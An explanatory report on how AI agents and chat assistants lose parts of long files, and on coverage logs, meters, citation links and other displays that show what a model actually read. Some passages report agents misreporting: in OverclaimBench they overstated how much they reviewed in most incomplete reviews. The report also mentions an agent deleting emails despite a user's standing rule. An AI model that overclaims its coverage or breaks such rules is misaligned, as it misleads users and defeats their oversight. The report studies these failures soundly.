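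To test whether length matters, the firm should subtract each bundle's short result from its long one and calculate a confidence interval from the 20 differences. If the two silent misses in the short files came from bundles that lost two and three clauses in the long version, the average difference is 22 points, give or take 15. Since the interval excludes zero, the firm can be fairly confident that the longer files made the results worse.

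Even if none of the 20 long files had a silent miss, the true share of long files with one could be as high as 14%.

The firm should upload the pages with the missed clauses separately to check that the assistant can recognise those clauses, and check any available log to see whether the pages reached the model. It can also add an extra instruction to some of the chats, such as writing dates in full, and check whether the answers still follow it after several more requests. When the vendor changes the model or the harness, the firm can run the same 40 files again, provided nobody has published them.

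## Interfaces and software that show what was read

If the lawyer's firm wants its assistant to show how much of a file it has read, the display can rely on the model's own account or on the harness's log of the text it passed to the model. The log is more reliable for files and pages. Agents in OverclaimBench misled the user in 80% of incomplete reviews, but Smyth and colleagues could measure coverage in every run from the transcripts.

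A useful log records what the tools returned, not what the agent requested, since an agent may ask for 300 pages and get 20. Smyth and colleagues did not count a file name, a path or a command as evidence of reading. They also had to collect the subagents' records, which different coding agents store differently.

The log can show that page 280 never reached the model. If the page did reach the model, neither the log nor the model's account shows whether the page influenced the answer.

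| Display | What it shows | What it misses | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context meter | How full the window is | Which pages are absent | Claude Code |
| Truncation or compaction notice | That the harness cut or replaced text | Often, which text | Gemini, Codex |
| Source link | A passage cited for a claim | Anything the answer leaves out | AI search products |
| Coverage list | Pages that never reached the model | Whether the other pages had any effect | Research tools, mostly |
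| Standing instructions | Rules still in the context | Whether the agent obeys them | Claude Code, for instruction files |
| Change view | Every altered line | Lines that should have changed | Coding agents |

### Meters and notices

In Claude Code, the user can type "/context" to see how much of the context window is in use, broken down by category. A sample in *Understanding Claude Code's /context command* (2026) shows 17,000 of 200,000 tokens in use, or 8%. *Use /context and /usage as routine telemetry, not as a fire drill* lists instruction files, tool results and the conversation among the categories. Some of this text is otherwise invisible to the user, such as the 4,200 tokens of system instructions that load first in the simulated session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*.

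The meter can warn of an approaching compaction, but only if the user looks in time. PhotoStructure's *Custom status lines for Claude Code* says that Claude Code doesn't show the figure by default until it is "arguably too late", and offers a script that keeps it on screen. The count can also be wrong. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code lists a fix for a bug that over-counted some tokens and triggered compaction too early.

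A meter also shows how full the window is, not how much of the file the model received. If a product puts 110,000 tokens of the lawyer's contracts into a 128,000-token window, the meter reads 86%, even though the model has only 55% of the file.

A notice is more useful if it names the missing part. Gemini's warning about large uploads doesn't name it, and Claude Code's "PARTIAL view" notice goes to the model. Users can sometimes spot a problem from a running list of the files an agent opens, but in early 2026 Anthropic shortened Claude Code's list to lines such as "Read 3 files". *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it* reports that developers objected, partly because the file names helped them catch mistakes early. Anthropic defended the change as a simplification that let users focus on edits and command output, and pointed to a verbose mode that shows the details.

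Boris Cherny of Anthropic, posting as bcherny, discussed the change with users online. One of them, steinnes, had often benefited from seeing the file names, because they showed when to interrupt and give the agent more context. Such comments come from people annoyed enough to post, so they don't show how many users read the list. Still, seeing the file names can let users step in before the agent has finished reading the wrong files, and a final report comes too late for that.

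### Links to source passages

A link from a claim to a page lets the lawyer check the claim quickly, but it can't lead to the four clauses that the answer omits. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) examined a model that marks the parts of a document supporting its answer. Most of the remaining misses were passages the model never quoted. Training that rewarded coverage reduced mainly these misses, so developers can improve the links, but the reader still sees only what the model quoted.

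Even a correct link to a passage is weak evidence that the passage shaped the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) identified components inside a model that promote citing. Slightly amplifying them restored over 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate processes.

Links can also make people too trusting. *HoT* (2025) had people judge answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with or without highlights connecting the reasoning to facts in the question. The highlights made people about 15 seconds faster, but also more likely to believe an answer was right.

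### Lists of what is missing

A harness can use its log to list unread pages without evaluating their contents. No major chat assistant appears to offer such a list for uploaded documents, though the Nous Research agent has a similar feature that warns about pages without text.

Listing important content that the answer left out is harder, because software has to decide what is important. *OmitEHR* ranks the sentences in a patient's record by importance and has a model check whether the summary covers them. It checked the top 100 sentences for each stay in a sample of 25 hospital stays. The summaries covered 49.9% of these sentences directly, touched on 25.1% indirectly and left out 25.0%, which gives a clinician an average of 25 possible omissions per stay to review.

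The experiment by Bedi and colleagues, described earlier, is the closest available test of whether such a display changes what people catch. The clinicians' own detection rose by ten points when software marked likely omissions, but this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08), since only three clinicians took part. With the markings, they also found 22.3% of all the omissions in places the software hadn't marked, so they didn't stop searching on their own.

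The markings brought more omissions to the reviewers' attention, but the final summaries may have been no better. An automatic check found that editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the markings, and clinicians didn't score the final summaries.

### Instructions and edits

A list of standing instructions could have shown Summer Yue that her rule against acting had disappeared. The constraint extractor already compiles such a list for the model, and a harness could show it to the user too. The user could then restore a lost rule or delete one that no longer applies. Claude Code's meter shows which instruction files are loaded, but it doesn't show a rule given in conversation separately from the rest of the message history. An agent can still break a rule that is on the list, since the agent in the recreated mailbox sometimes deleted emails even after the user had repeated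 the rule.

The harness can compare a document before and after the model edits it. If the model swaps two suppliers' notice periods in the lawyer's schedule, the comparison shows two changed lines, even if the new values look plausible. It won't show that a later clause should have changed too. If the document has been reorganised, almost every line has moved and the comparison is hard to read. Software could then match the rows by supplier and show only the values that differ.

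### Small calls and exact quotations

One way to reduce the loss itself, rather than only display it, is to divide the work into small model calls and check the results with ordinary software. Duran, Tobler and Vallières (2026), in *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, did this to find out which hospitals use which software products. Their system keeps only claims that come with a quotation from a web page.

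One model call reads a whole page and proposes claims with quotations. If a quotation doesn't name both the hospital and the product, another call reads the page to work out what it refers to. Software then checks that the quotation is on the page, and five separate calls vote on whether the evidence supports the claim. Each of the five gets at most 6,000 characters of the page, plus anything the previous call passed on.

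The exact check is necessary because models sometimes join pieces of text that aren't next to each other into one quotation. This happened in about one quotation in eleven, with a rate of 6% when the model had one claim to report and 15% when it had four to seven.

On pages about 61 products, 94% of the claims the system kept were correct, and it kept 71% of the correct claims that the first call had proposed. The 71% doesn't account for correct claims the first call missed, and there could be many, since three identical calls on one page returned 1, 39 and 2 claims. Models also wrote the answer key, and a person checked only part of it.

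The narrow excerpts also led the voters to reject correct claims. The voters rejected 594 claims that the earlier call had confirmed from the whole page, and 391 of these were correct. The deciding evidence was often outside the excerpt, such as a "Trusted by" heading above a row of logos. Similarly, a voter that sees only a termination clause can't account for a definition on page 3 that changes its meaning. This design suits a catalogue in which a false entry does more harm than a missing one. A lawyer who needs every clause would want looser voting and more than one attempt at proposing claims.

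### Documents with an index

He and colleagues reduced the loss by making books easier to navigate. They split each book at its chapter headings, or into pieces of about 4,000 words if it had none. A model wrote a short description of each piece and listed the people and places in it. The agent could read this index before choosing what to open.

The index didn't help Codex with a single book but did help with twenty. It seemed to help weaker set-ups even with one book. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on multiple-choice questions in Claude Code rose from 74% to 87%, though the lower score varied a lot between runs. On questions in Chinese about twenty books, the index gave no clear benefit.

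GPT-5.4 mini's multiple-choice score in the Pi harness fell from 91% to 64% when the researchers added more structure, making every chapter a separate package and keeping all the descriptions permanently in the context. They attribute the drop to the descriptions filling the context before the agent had chosen a chapter.

An index with one line per contract would also give the lawyer the total number of contracts, which a coverage list needs. If the index has 100 contracts and the log shows that the agent opened 60, software can list the other 40. But the index may also cause the agent to skip a contract whose description doesn't mention its change-of-ownership clause.

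### Reading in parts

A harness can also send every part of a file to the model in turn. If the lawyer's 300 pages are split into ten parts of 30, an ordinary program can make sure none is skipped. Variations listed by He and colleagues include trees of summaries, short notes on each page with the option of looking up the original, and teams of agents that each read one part.

This works well if each part can be judged alone. The amendment on page 280 is in a different part from the clause it changes, so the program has to bring the two together. Comparing every pair of the ten parts takes

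**10 × 9 / 2 = 45 calls**

At 40,000 tokens per pair, that is 1.8 million tokens, nine times the length of the file. Combining notes uses fewer tokens, but if a note omits the amendment, every later step will be missing it too.

### Working with a short context

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, argue that models rarely need to hold so much text at once. They stored long inputs as files and had agents search them and read short passages, normally up to 6,000 characters at a time. In the strictest version of most tests, the agent's context could hold 16,000 tokens, and compaction began at 12,000. The table compares percentage scores for this version with those for putting the whole input in the context.

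| Test | Claude Opus 4.5, whole input | Claude Opus 4.5, short context | GPT-5.6 Sol, whole input | GPT-5.6 Sol, short context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2, varied long documents | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| AA-LCR, reasoning across documents | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| LOONG, perfect answers | 38.9 | 53.4 | 44.4 | 51.9 |
| Counting-Stars, all numbers correct | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
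| RULER, share of required answers found | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |

The gains on RULER are probably overstated. The inputs had 256,000 and 500,000 tokens, but Opus 4.5's window holds 200,000, so it can't have received the whole text. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score is also suspicious, because Sandlund found that the older GPT-5.4 scored at least 93% on RULER with inputs of up to 320,000 tokens. AA-LCR is a fairer comparison because its inputs average about 100,000 tokens, and on that benchmark the short context helped Opus 4.5 a great deal but GPT-5.6 Sol hardly at all.

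Results were similar on six tests of long tasks, such as repairing software. Frequent compaction changed Opus 4.5's scores by −3.7 to +5.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by −3.3 to +4.4. Some open models' scores fell much more. Qwen 3 Coder Next fixed 53.0% of software problems with its full history and 3.6% with the tightest limit.

The cost savings are partly hypothetical. On LongBench v2, the cost of running GPT-5.6 Sol at list prices rose from $79.20 to $90.20. The paper's estimate of $18.04 assumes that vendors would charge less for short contexts because they are cheaper to run.

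Belcak and colleagues don't rule out that some tasks benefit from a long context. Their instructions told the agent to read only what it needed, and on the document tests the amount it read hardly grew with the length of the input, so it read a smaller share of longer files. Reading a small share is fine for finding a supplier's notice address but not for listing every termination clause. Even on Counting-Stars, which asks for 32 marked numbers, the short-context agents averaged 99.7% but got the full set right only 81.2% of the time.

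The summaries that worked best in their tests contained a nearly exact copy of the original task. Such a copy would preserve a rule in the lawyer's first message, but not necessarily one added an hour later.

### A coverage report for 240 pages

Suppose the lawyer asks an agent to find every change-of-ownership clause in a 240-page file without altering the originals. The harness could attach this invented report to the answer:

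| Line | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. File received | 240 pages | Upload record |
| 2. No readable text | Pages 201–212, scanned | Text extraction |
| 3. Not opened | Pages 171–200, no search match | Tool log |
| 4. Read | 198 of 240 pages (82.5%) | Text returned by tools |
| 5. Read only by a subagent | Pages 61–130 | Subagent log |
| 6. Compacted before the answer | Pages 1–60 | Compaction log |
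| 7. Quotations | 8 of 9 match, clause 6 not found on page 118 | Text comparison |
| 8. Instructions in force | "Don't alter the originals" | List kept by the harness |
| 9. Original file | Unchanged | File comparison |

Line 1 gives the total that the other counts are measured against. If the harness left the 12 scanned pages in line 2 out of that total, coverage would rise to 198 out of 228, or 87%, even though the agent had read no more pages. The lawyer can also see from lines 2 and 3 that the next steps are to run text recognition on the scans and have the agent read the other 30 pages.

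Line 4 counts a page only if all its text reached an agent. Lines 5 and 6 show that the main agent may not have that text when it writes the answer. Here it had only summaries of pages 1–130, so it was working from the full text of 68 pages, or 28% of the file.

The failed match in line 7 could mean that the agent invented the quotation or joined two real passages together, so the lawyer should look at page 118. Line 8 lets the lawyer see whether the instruction survived compaction, and line 9 shows whether the agent followed it. None of the lines shows whether the agent understood the pages it read.

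### Ignored warnings and false comfort

People may learn to ignore these displays, especially a notice that appears under every answer. Even specific markings can fail. In Bedi and colleagues' study, clinicians edited unsupported sentences at similar rates whether or not the software had marked them. A product could keep the full report one click away and interrupt the reader only when pages are missing, to list those pages.

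A full bar can also reassure people too much. In OverclaimBench, the agent touched every file in about a third of runs but read every line in only 19.3%, and it sometimes failed to report defects in passages it had read. A bar should therefore measure lines or pages and be labeled "opened" rather than "reviewed".

An experiment could measure this false comfort by giving reviewers the same flawed summary with no coverage bar, an accurate bar or a bar that is always full, and counting the omissions they find. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) used a similar design, randomly assigning people to see zero, one or five citations and giving some of them links taken from other people's questions.

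### Cost and commercial pressure

A report like the one above costs little to produce because the harness already has most of the records. Judging what is missing costs more. Bedi and colleagues estimate $0.87 per document for their longest texts, which is a lot for a free chat, though not for a contract review. Reading every page also takes time, and users complain about waiting. After Anthropic set Claude Code's default reasoning effort to high in February 2026, some users reported that the model occasionally thought for too long, and Anthropic changed the default.

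Vendors may also have little to gain from completeness. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) compared research reports from two systems on 17 topics. On 13 of them, assessors preferred the system that covered fewer of the required points overall. That system cost $0.52 per topic, against $2.82 for the other. Its reports were easier to read on every topic, which may explain the preference. Still, a developer who relied on such ratings would choose the less complete system. A product that shows its gaps may also look worse than a competitor that has the same gaps but doesn't show them.

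Many vendors publish their limits in help pages, and none of this shows that vendors hide them deliberately. Poor visibility can also hurt vendors. In spring 2026, changes to Claude Code lowered the quality of its work. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but found them hard to distinguish from normal variation and at first didn't reproduce the problems in its own use and tests. The company reversed one of the changes on 20 April.
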